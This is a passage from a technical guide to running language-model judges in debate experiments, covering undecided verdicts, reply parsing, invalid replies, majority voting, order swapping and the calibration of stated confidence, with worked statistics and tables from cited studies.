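| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% |

The main prompt clearly works better on mixed evidence, but it has a price. The judges wrongly called one-sided evidence conflicting more often under it, by 2 to 15 percentage points. (Xu's discussion describes this as a decrease, but the reported figures show an increase.)

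Failing to notice the conflict does not explain all of these errors. Xu showed the judges the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check on this test, so their results provide little evidence.

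Having the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict lowered the error rate by 8 to 11 points for three of the four. But much of GPT-5.6 Terra's gain came from using the conflict label more freely. The change removed 17 of its unjustified verdicts and added 11 false reports of conflict.

Stated confidence was a poor substitute for the missing label. In an earlier run with a panel of three older models, the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on mixed evidence and 0.93 when it took a side correctly. For example, the panel answered "refuted" with 96% confidence to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted the claim for healthy people, but with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Majority voting also hid doubt. In 13 of the 27 wrongly decided cases with complete votes, one model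 had declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it.

The exact rates depend on labels that may be unreliable. When two reviewers independently relabelled 20 of the claims, one marked three as truly conflicting and the other marked two different ones. Debates also differ from fact-checks because one of the two answers is usually right, so "undecided" describes the judge's knowledge rather than the evidence. Still, Xu's results are a good reason to expect that simply adding UNDECIDED to a debate prompt will catch only some of the doubtful cases.

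The prompt should define the third option to cover both debates where neither side made its case and debates where both did. Xu's results suggest that judges do not apply a label written for one of these situations to the other. When the only third option was "not enough evidence", Claude Haiku 4.5 took a side on 84% of the claims with conflicting evidence.

Undecided verdicts also make accuracy harder to compare between judges. Suppose a judge leaves 20 of 100 debates undecided and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 80% on the debates it decided (80% coverage), or 74% on all 100 if each undecided debate counts as half right. Only the second figure is comparable with the accuracy of a forced-choice judge that decided all 100. A prompt can avoid the problem by including a separate field for which answer an undecided judge leans towards.

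### Reasoning, scale, labels and names

A judge can use its written reasoning to reach a verdict only if it writes the reasoning first, but this makes the reply longer and can make the verdict harder to find. In the speech-rating experiment of Sternlicht and colleagues, asking for a short justification first made the replies of several small models harder to parse, although it made those of Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-4.1-nano much easier. Kenton and colleagues found that putting the reasoning first didn't reliably improve debate judges' accuracy either. If the prompt asks for both a winner and a confidence, the winner should come first, so that the confidence refers to a choice already stated.

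*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models' ratings agree best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. But agreement with human ratings is different from calibration, and six levels are too few for a probability because they cannot separate 90% from 99%. A percentage is better for expressing probabilities, even though models tend to use a handful of round numbers. Some instructions can make them use more of the scale.

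Labels alone can affect the verdict. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, when choosing a winner, strongly favoured the side labelled "-1" in one set of labels but showed no significant preference between "P" and "C". GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the test is easy to repeat by swapping the labels, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how many verdicts change.

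The debaters' names should also be neutral. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists visible model names and references to authorities among the things that can sway a model judge, so a transcript should not reveal that one speaker is a newer model or a "professor". Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by calling their debaters Alice and Bob. But Alice always defends answer 1 and always appears first, so if a judge picks answer 1 too often, the cause could be the name, the digit or the position. Assigning the names at random would at least rule out the name.

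### Parsing the reply

A parser is the program that extracts the verdict from the judge's text. The following procedure works for every format in the first table:

1. **Read one fixed field.** Ask for the verdict on the last line and ignore the rest of the reply. A search through the whole text for "B" or "2" will also find "Debater B claims" and "in round 2". If the field appears twice with different values, treat the reply as invalid.
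2. **Check the values.** The label must be one of those offered, the number must be in range, and the winner must match the number. `VERDICT: B` with `P_A: 80` fails. Don't repair it by turning 80 into 20, because the slip could equally be in the letter.
3. **Retry once.** Use the same prompt and settings, keep the first reply on file, and never retry because of who won.
4. **Report the invalid replies.** Give their share before and after the retry, separately for each judge and protocol, and state how the analysis counts those that remain.

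Xu used a stricter rule for the third step and retried only when the connection failed, never when a reply was unreadable. This prevents retries from favouring debates that the judge finds easy to answer. Of 1,140 requests, 21 needed a retry, and all of those then succeeded. Only two replies contained no usable verdict, and one of them was a refusal. When more replies are unreadable, one retry recovers useful data, and reporting both rates shows how much the retry changed.

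The log should also record which company ran an open-weight model. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the 279 claims that could be compared.

### How invalid replies bias accuracy

Invalid replies are unlikely to be a random sample of all replies. Kenton and colleagues saw few of them overall, but their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, failed to answer on three datasets when the prompt included six worked examples. They suspect the text had become too long for it. If long or confusing debates produce most of the invalid replies, dropping them leaves a set of questions that is easier than the original.

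Suppose a judge gives 80 valid verdicts on 100 debates and 68 are right. Suppose also that it would have got 11 of the other 20 right if it had answered properly, so that its accuracy on all 100 would be 79%. The reported figure depends on what the experimenter does with the 20:

| Treatment of the 20 invalid replies | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 85% |
| Count them as wrong | 68% |
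| Guess at random | 78% on average |
| Record "A", with the right answer in position A half of the time | 78% on average |
| Record "A", with the right answer always in position A | 88% |

The problem in the last row could occur in practice. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first in the runs that used only one order. In those runs, a parser that falls back on the first label would count every unreadable reply as a correct verdict. Random guessing comes close to the truth in this example only because the judge would have done little better than chance on those debates. It also moves every protocol's measured accuracy towards 50%, so it can hide a real difference between protocols.

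Invalid replies distort comparisons between protocols most when the invalid rates differ. If the same judge replied properly to all 100 consultancies and got 79 right, the two protocols would be equally good, but dropping invalid replies would give debate a lead of 6 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by comparing formats only on questions that produced valid results in all of them, and they excluded less than 5% of any dataset for exceeding output limits. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to those questions. *SLMJury* (2026) keeps every reply in the denominator, so an unreadable one cannot count as correct, and reports the share of readable replies next to accuracy.

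Reporting the two extremes requires no assumptions about the missing verdicts. In the example, accuracy would be 68% if all the missing verdicts were wrong and 88% if all were right. If one protocol's lower limit is above the other's upper limit, invalid replies cannot explain its lead in that sample.

The neutral replacement for a missing probability is 50%, which adds a Brier penalty of 0.25 for each missing verdict. Sternlicht and colleagues mark unreadable ratings as −1, which is harmless as long as the code is excluded from averages. If ten such codes were averaged with 90 valid ratings whose mean is 3.5, the mean would fall to 3.05.

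## Asking the judge repeatedly and in both orders

### From votes to a fraction

The experimenter turns forced choices into a vote fraction by sending the judge the same transcript $n$ times and counting the verdicts. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, has to be above zero, or the replies will be nearly identical. If $k$ of the verdicts are for answer A, the vote fraction for A is $\hat v = k/n$.

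This is an estimate of $v$, the share that A would win over an unlimited number of calls. Its standard error is $\sqrt{v(1-v)/n}$, which is about 0.14 for 7 votes in 10. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is the familiar way to get a 95% interval, but it breaks down for a unanimous vote, where the estimated error is zero. The Wilson interval avoids that problem (with $z = 1.96$):

$$\frac{\hat v + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat v(1-\hat v)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

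For 7 votes in 10, the 95% Wilson interval is $(0.70 + 0.192 \pm 0.343)/1.384$, or about 0.40 to 0.89. So a 7 to 3 split doesn't establish that the judge usually favours A.

| Votes for A | Vote fraction | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.78 |

Estimating the probability $v$ that the judge votes for a given side to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 320 votes. Sampling error also worsens the Brier score, adding $v(1-v)/n$ on average for $n$ votes. With $v = 0.7$, that is 0.07 for three votes and 0.02 for ten, which is large given that a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score gives an infinite penalty when a unanimous vote is wrong. A common fix is to add one imaginary vote to each side, so that ten out of ten becomes 11 out of 12, or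 92%.

The vote fraction also depends on the temperature. If a judge replies with a single letter and gives A a 70% probability at temperature 1, A will win about 84% of the votes at temperature 0.5 and only 60% at temperature 2. In an experiment on essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) traced between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge, to the experimenters' choice of sampling temperature. Vote fractions are therefore only comparable at the same temperature.

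### Why a unanimous judge can be wrong

A vote fraction measures how consistently the judge gives a verdict, not how likely the verdict is to be right, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. If A wins nine votes in ten, the judge is right 90% of the time on this debate if A is the correct answer, and 10% of the time if B is. More votes would make the 90% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which answer is correct.

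This is not rare. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, answered 2,000 questions ten times each and was right all ten times on 48.2% of them and wrong all ten times on 36.5%. If those had been debates with two possible answers, the wrong replies would all have agreed, and only 57% of the model's unanimous verdicts would have been right. Gemma was answering questions rather than judging, and larger models should do better, but any judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

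Judges showed a similar pattern in the essay-scoring experiment. Nine of the twelve reached the target for consistency with a single score per essay, so repeating the call could improve consistency only a little. On three of the four essay sets, however, even the best judge came no closer to the human scores than two trained human raters came to each other. Part of the error came from each judge's own tendency to score too harshly or too leniently, which repeated calls could measure more precisely but not remove.

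Some errors in judging debates come from the transcript itself. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of their human judges' wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor evidence. Asking the judge again won't supply a decisive quote that the transcript lacks.

### What majority voting gained

Khan and colleagues tested majority voting on 400 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, reasoning before each verdict at temperature 0.8. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy in debate by about 4 percentage points, a 19% cut in errors, and further votes did not improve accuracy. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

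If 4 points are 19% of the errors, the judge was wrong about 21% of the time with one vote, so its accuracy went from about 79% to 83%. (Rounding in the two published figures allows a starting point anywhere from 76% to 82%.) A majority of three is right when at least two votes are right. If each vote had an independent 79% chance on every debate, that would happen

$$3q^2 - 2q^3 = 3(0.79)^2 - 2(0.79)^3 \approx 0.89$$

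of the time. Voting should then have gained almost 10 points, more than twice what it did.

The prediction fails because debates differ in difficulty, so the judge's errors pile up on the same ones. The invented mix of 100 debates below reproduces the observed result almost exactly:

| How often the judge is right | Debates | Correct with one vote | Correct with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 45 | 45 | 45 |
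| 80% of the time | 42 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| Never | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78.6 | 82.6 |

Voting helps only in the middle group. With more votes, this mix would keep improving towards 87%, but Khan and colleagues did not see that improvement. One explanation is that the judge is right less than half the time on some debates. Voting lowers the judge's accuracy on those debates. For example, a 40% chance of being right falls to 35% with three votes. Khan and colleagues could also have missed a small further gain, because the standard error with 400 questions is almost 2 points.

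In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) calculates how much voting can help when the chance of success varies from question to question in an unknown way. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two verdicts on the same question disagree, so a judge that rarely contradicts itself has little to gain. Applied to accuracies of 79% and 83%, Liu's exact bounds imply that two of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the same debate disagreed between 9% and 27% of the time. If the votes were independent and the debates equally hard, they would disagree 33% of the time.

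The same reasoning explains the consultancy result. Suppose the judge sides with the consultant 80% of the time, whichever answer the consultant defends. The majority of three votes then sides with the consultant 90% of the time. This raises accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer and lowers it by the same amount when the consultant defends the wrong one, so average accuracy stays at 50%.

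Raising the temperature makes repeated verdicts disagree more, which gives voting more errors to correct, but it can also make each verdict less accurate. In a duplicate-question detection task, Liu raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2.0. The gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points, while the accuracy of single verdicts fell. Some of the gain from voting at a high temperature therefore only recovers accuracy lost by raising the temperature. An experiment should also compare the majority verdict with a single verdict at a low temperature.

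Before collecting several votes per debate for a whole experiment, an experimenter can run the judge twice on each debate in a sample with known answers. If exactly one of the two verdicts is correct more than twice as often as both are wrong, the majority of three votes will be more accurate than a single vote, apart from sampling error in the counts. Voting may still help if the sample doesn't meet this condition. The number of votes should be odd, because four votes with ties broken at random are no more accurate than three.

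Asking different judges can remove errors that one judge would repeat. Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of several people on the same question and raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The best pooling rules added up the confidence given to each answer instead of counting votes. It is still unclear whether pooling cancelled out mistakes by the judges or by the debaters.

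### Swapping the order

Repeated votes don't remove position bias if every vote comes from the same layout. To correct for this bias, the experimenter shows the judge each debate in both orders, once with answer X labelled A and its debater's speeches first, and once with X labelled B and its debater's speeches second. The experimenter then counts the votes for X under either label.

Suppose X gets 9 of 10 votes when it comes first and 5 of 10 when it comes second. The average is 0.70, and the 40-point gap suggests that position may have mattered. A debate where X gets 7 of 10 votes in each order has the same average but no gap. With ten votes per order, a 40-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence about a single debate. Averaging the gaps over many debates gives a good estimate of the judge's position bias.

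With one verdict per order, X wins if both verdicts favour it. If they disagree, the debate counts as 50% or goes to someone for review. Some disagreements come from how the verdict is read rather than from the debate, as with the first-token readout of the Qwen3 judges.

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tested whether this was worth doubling the number of judgements and found no significant change in mean accuracy and only a small reduction in variance. Their judges did have a position bias, which was often larger in debate than under the other protocols. They concluded that randomising which answer comes first was enough.

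The two recommendations come from different designs. Khan and colleagues' single-order runs always put the correct answer first, so any preference for the first position raised accuracy. A judge that is right 85% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 65% when it comes second would score 85% in that design, but 75% if it judged each question in both orders. Random order would also give 75% on average. With the 128 questions per task that Kenton and colleagues drew, an uneven split of positions would typically move the result by less than one point.

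For the second order, Khan and colleagues kept the same debate and swapped the positions, while Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate. With a new debate, the verdict may change because of the new arguments, so a change doesn't show whether the judge would have reversed itself on the same arguments.

Randomising the order is therefore enough for an experiment that reports only average accuracy. It doesn't help when a single verdict matters, because the order still favours one side of that debate. The judge should then see the same debate in both orders. This needn't take more votes, since ten votes can be split into five for each order.

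Swapping the order of the answers in the judge's prompt can't correct an advantage that arose during the debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that when debaters speak in turn, the second speaker has a significant advantage, presumably because that speaker can answer the other's latest argument. To correct for this, the experimenter needs a second debate in which the debaters defend the same answers but switch speaking order.

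### How much verdicts vary between identical calls

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Two single verdicts on the same task disagree more often than that, since either one can be the minority verdict. On half of the tasks, no more than about 5% of verdicts went against the majority, while on more than a quarter of them, over 20% did.

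A single verdict matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 votes on average. On the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority. Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but the experiment had no answer key to check them against.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 72% of the tasks, even by majority vote. This is poor evidence of position bias, because GPT-4o-mini had written that response itself and may have favoured it for that reason. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which is a more useful result for debate experiments. Votes under one prompt don't capture that uncertainty, but the experimenter can spread them over several wordings.

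Other measurements of how often judges repeat their verdicts vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chatbot conversations, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

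Temperature zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In Yagubyan's experiment, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still split its votes evenly on one task. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at temperature zero on three benchmarks. The variance in verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached about 40% on close calls. Yagubyan suspects that rounding differences and the way servers batch requests cause the remaining variation. If so, a vote fraction at temperature zero partly reflects how busy the server was. The fraction may flag a close call, but it can't be used as a probability.

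Switching to a different judge can change the verdict more than rerunning the same one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* also checked 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges also disagreed often and was unanimous on only 38.3% of its decisions about 60 debates. The panel gave the opposition 71.7% of the wins on topics chosen to be balanced, and the paper's main findings do not rely on the panel's verdicts.

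The closest evidence on repeatedly asking a judge to write a number comes from quality ratings, not from stated confidence in a debate verdict. In a test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 replies five times each. The typical standard deviation of the five ratings was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average ratings ranked the replies equally well at all three temperatures, so averaging removed most of the effect of the added variation.

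### Averaging stated confidence instead of counting votes

If the judge runs several times anyway, it can write a confidence each time, and the experimenter can average the numbers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this with the vote fraction at equal numbers of calls. Three open-weight reasoning models answered questions from 17 tasks. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over the replies that gave the majority answer, and also tried a combined score, the mean of that average and the vote fraction. The table gives the AUROC of each score (guessing would get 0.5):

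| Subject | Calls | Stated confidence | Vote fraction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Science and engineering | 2 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Science and engineering | 8 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence outperforms the vote fraction on average, but on law questions with eight calls, the vote fraction scored 0.67 and stated confidence 0.59. The combined score is a better choice than either signal alone, because it performs better with two calls than they do with eight.

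Smaller comparisons give less clear results. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the average of ten stated confidences with the vote fraction on 50 graduate-level science questions. The vote fraction correlated slightly better with correctness, and stated confidence was better for setting aside doubtful answers, but both differences could be due to chance. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) compared methods using the same number of tokens rather than the same number of calls. On factual questions, one stated confidence after longer reasoning did almost as well as a measure based on many short samples.

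All of these models were answering questions, but *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested judges, and it measured calibration instead of ranking. It compared a single stated confidence with the vote fraction from ten calls, which takes about ten times as much compute. On JudgeBench, each method had the lower expected calibration error for four of the eight judges. For Llama 70B, the error was 0.15 with stated confidence and 0.22 with votes. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was 0.13 with stated confidence and 0.10 with votes. Ten votes are therefore not reliably better than one stated confidence.

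None of these studies compares the two methods on debate judges with equal compute. On the present evidence, the sensible choice is to ask for a winner and a confidence in every call, since the confidence adds only a few tokens. Suppose the judge chooses A in seven of ten replies, with an average confidence of 80%, and B in the other three, with an average of 65%. The vote fraction for A is 0.70, and the combined score is $(0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75$. That score ignores the confidence stated in the three replies for B. In a debate with two answers, the experimenter can include it by converting every reply to a probability for A and averaging all ten, which gives $(7 \times 0.80 + 3 \times 0.35)/10 \approx 0.67$.

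## Testing and improving a model judge's stated confidence

When a judge writes that it is 90% confident, its verdicts may not be right 90% of the time. To check, the experimenter needs to run debates with known answers, using the same judge, prompt and protocol as in the main experiment.

### A test on debates with known answers

1. Collect a verdict and a stated confidence for each debate. Use one debate per question if possible, because debates on the same question tend to go right or wrong together.
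2. Group the verdicts by stated confidence. If the judge uses only a few numbers, each number can be its own group.
3. In each group, subtract the share of correct verdicts from the average stated confidence. This is the calibration gap, and a positive gap means overconfidence. The expected calibration error combines these gaps into one number.
4. Compute the Brier score over all the verdicts, and compare it with the 0.25 for always answering 50%.
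5. Count how many different numbers the judge used, and how often it used the most common one.

Suppose a judge states 90% on 100 debates and gets 75 of them right. The calibration gap is 15 percentage points, and the Brier score is $(75 \times 0.1^2 + 25 \times 0.9^2)/100 = 0.21$. If the judge had stated 75% each time, the score would have been $(75 \times 0.25^2 + 25 \times 0.75^2)/100 = 0.1875$. For any group of verdicts with the same stated confidence $p$ and accuracy $a$, the Brier score splits into two parts:

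$$\mathrm{BS} = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first part is the squared gap, here $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and the judge can remove it by stating a confidence that matches its accuracy. The second part shrinks only if the judge can tell which verdicts are more likely to be right. If it could split the same 100 verdicts into 50 that are right 95% of the time and 50 that are right 55% of the time, and stated those percentages, its score would fall to 0.1475. A judge that writes the same number every time can't make that split, which is why the fifth step matters.

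Hsiao turns the fifth step into a score called spread. Divide the probability scale into $B$ equal bins, and let $q_b$ be the share of verdicts in bin $b$:

$$\mathrm{Spread} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \sqrt{q_b}$$

With ten bins, spread is 1 if the verdicts are evenly distributed across them and 0.32 if they all fall in one. A higher spread isn't always better. A perfect judge that gave answer A either 0% or 100%, equally often, would have a spread of only 0.45, while a judge that wrote random numbers would have a spread close to 1.

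Small samples make the gaps unreliable. If a judge states 90% confidence and gets 75 of 100 verdicts right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 66% to 82%, so it is overconfident by somewhere between 8 and 24 points. With 15 of 20 right, the interval is 53% to 89%, which barely excludes 90%. Chance also raises the expected calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated judge with 75% accuracy in every group would show an error of about 8 points if each group held 20 verdicts. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier and log scores, which don't require grouping the verdicts.

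### How the advice changed

Research on stated confidence started with models answering questions. As Fang, Zhao and colleagues recount in *REHEARSE* (2026), Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could write well-calibrated probabilities without access to its token probabilities. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence did better than token probabilities on factual questions. Xiong and colleagues compared prompting methods in 2024 and, according to *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found modest gains, but the models remained overconfident.

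The usual advice for judges became to prefer logprobs. Hsiao traces this advice to G-Eval, a 2023 method for rating text. Its developers noticed that judges' written ratings cluster on a few whole numbers, so they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its token probability. A judge that gives "4" a 60% chance and "5" a 40% chance then scores the text at 4.4. A 2025 study by Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this kind of averaging also beat written verdicts when judges compared pairs or ranked lists.

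Hsiao argues that the advice no longer holds for recent models, but the direct comparison with logprobs is narrow. It covers four GPT models and measures how well scores agree with people's ratings of summaries, particularly on criteria where people disagree. It doesn't compare the calibration of the two signals.

### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each with one correct and one subtly wrong response. Each model picked a response and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77% of the pairs, to 74.2 points for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%.

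Six of the 14 judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. They may have counted unreadable replies as errors, or required a judge to be right in both orders. Either rule would exaggerate the overconfidence of the weakest judges, so the results for the stronger ones are more trustworthy.

GPT-4.1 had an error of 26.4 points, but its numbers still carried information. The study gives the accuracy of verdicts whose confidence lay within 5, 10 and 15 points of either end of the scale, and subtraction gives the accuracy in between:

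| Distance of GPT-4.1's stated confidence from the end of the scale | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 100% |
| 5 to 10 points | 129 | 83% |
| 10 to 15 points | 127 | 54% |
| More than 15 points | 90 | 46% |

Presumably nearly all of these confidences were near 100 rather than near 0. If so, accuracy fell 29 points while stated confidence fell only about five. An experimenter who took the numbers literally would accept many verdicts at "88%" that were only about as accurate as chance. With this table, the experimenter would know to keep only the verdicts above about 90%.

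Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the vote fraction from ten calls for 9 of the 14 models, and a lower error than token probabilities for 6 of the 8 models where those were available.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies report much smaller errors, sometimes for the same models. The main reason seems to be that a judge's stated confidence changes little with the difficulty of the task, while its accuracy changes a lot. The table compares errors, in percentage points, on JudgeBench and on easier tasks. In the first four rows, all the figures come from Radharapu and colleagues, and the easier task is RewardBench, which consists largely of chat responses. In the last three rows, the JudgeBench figures come from Tian and colleagues and the others from Hsiao, whose judges decided whether a source text supported a claim.

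| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench error | Easier task accuracy | Easier task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama 8B | 55% | 26.3 | 84% | 0.7 |
| Llama 70B | 64% | 14.5 | 89% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% | 10.7 | 94% | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 80% | 12.7 | 92% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39.3 | 81% | 8.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 82% | 11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18.0 | 81% | 8.4 |

J1-Llama 8B, a model trained specifically to judge, is the clearest case of confidence changing much less than accuracy. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the model's average confidence on RewardBench must have been 84% or 85%. If it was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench, its average there was 81%, only three or four points lower, although its accuracy was almost 30 points lower. It looked very well calibrated on RewardBench because its usual confidence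 happened to match its accuracy there.

Task difficulty can reverse the ranking of methods. Radharapu and colleagues compared stated confidence with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is right. They trained each judge's probe on 4,000 verdicts with known answers. The probe had lower calibration error than stated confidence for all eight judges on JudgeBench, but higher error for all eight on RewardBench, where it was too cautious. The probe requires the model's activations, so it can't be used with a judge that returns only text.

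The prompts also differ in order. Tian and colleagues asked for the verdict, then the confidence, then the explanation, so a model without hidden reasoning had to state its confidence before writing any analysis. The judges in Radharapu and colleagues' study reasoned first.

Some studies measure calibration, and others measure ranking, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues found that Qwen 32B's stated confidence ranked its JudgeBench verdicts moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.51 for its token probabilities. Both scored 0.47 for Llama 8B, slightly worse than guessing. On three of the four workplace checks where Qi and colleagues tested both, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence ranked verdicts worse than its token probabilities did. Because these results measure ranking, they don't contradict a finding that stated confidence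 is better calibrated.

### Prompts that change the number

Hsiao tested two additions to a judge's prompt. One is a warning that begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and asks the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong. The other asks the judge to argue for "True", then for "False", and then decide. Ten models checked 2,700 claims against source texts, with 300 claims from each of nine datasets. The two additions together cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9 to 3.8 points. (The detailed results, which the table below uses, put the change at 9.1 to 3.3.)

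| Judge | Basic prompt | With warning | With both sides argued | With both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 11.2 |

The warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It lowered the error for all ten models. Arguing both sides barely changed the average, and it made calibration slightly worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when added to the warning. A debate judge has already read both sides, so the warning is the addition to try first.

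Together, the additions lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true and on false claims) by 1.8 percentage points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", but it includes models released as late as June 2025.

A debate prompt shouldn't copy the wording of Hsiao's prompt unchanged. The full warning tells the judge that it is especially overconfident when it answers "False", and a similar warning in a debate would push the judge towards one of the two positions. The prompt also defines a confidence of 25 to 34 as weak evidence for the chosen answer, with the opposite perhaps "equally valid". When there are only two possible answers, equally valid means 50%, so a scale from 50 to 100 is clearer.

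The warning probably works because these judges were overconfident. A judge that is already calibrated, like J1-Llama 8B on RewardBench, would presumably become underconfident if it followed the warning. An experimenter should therefore run the test above with and without the warning before adopting it.

Feedback can also lower the number. Fang and colleagues had models play a game in which they answered 50 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, with points awarded by a logarithmic rule. At 90% confidence, a right answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then put the record of the game before every new question, along with an instruction to think step by step. Across four models and three question sets, the average calibration error fell from 31.1 to 13.0 percentage points.

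Most of that improvement came from the step-by-step reasoning, which cut the error to 16.6 points without the game, while the game alone cut it only to 27.9. Reasoning also raised average accuracy from 64% to 78%, so much of the gap closed because accuracy rose toward the confidence the judge already stated. A judge that already reasons has less to gain. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, the error fell from 10.1 to 8.7 points with both parts and to 8.0 with the game alone. Radharapu and colleagues report that prompting judges to voice uncertainty in their reasoning also improves calibration.

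A more expensive approach has one model read the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several others before it gives its own. In the test by Tian and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 77% to 86% and cut its calibration error from 11.8 to 6.4 points. GPT-4o gained no accuracy in the same role, and its calibration error rose from 39.3 to 44.1 points. A majority vote among the models was 80% accurate, with a calibration error of 10.8 points, so an experimenter who can't test the combining model is safer using the vote.

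### Recalibrating the number afterwards

The experimenter can also leave the prompt alone and correct the number. Recalibration fits a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy on debates with known answers, then applies it to new verdicts. The simplest map is temperature scaling, which has one parameter $T$ and is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

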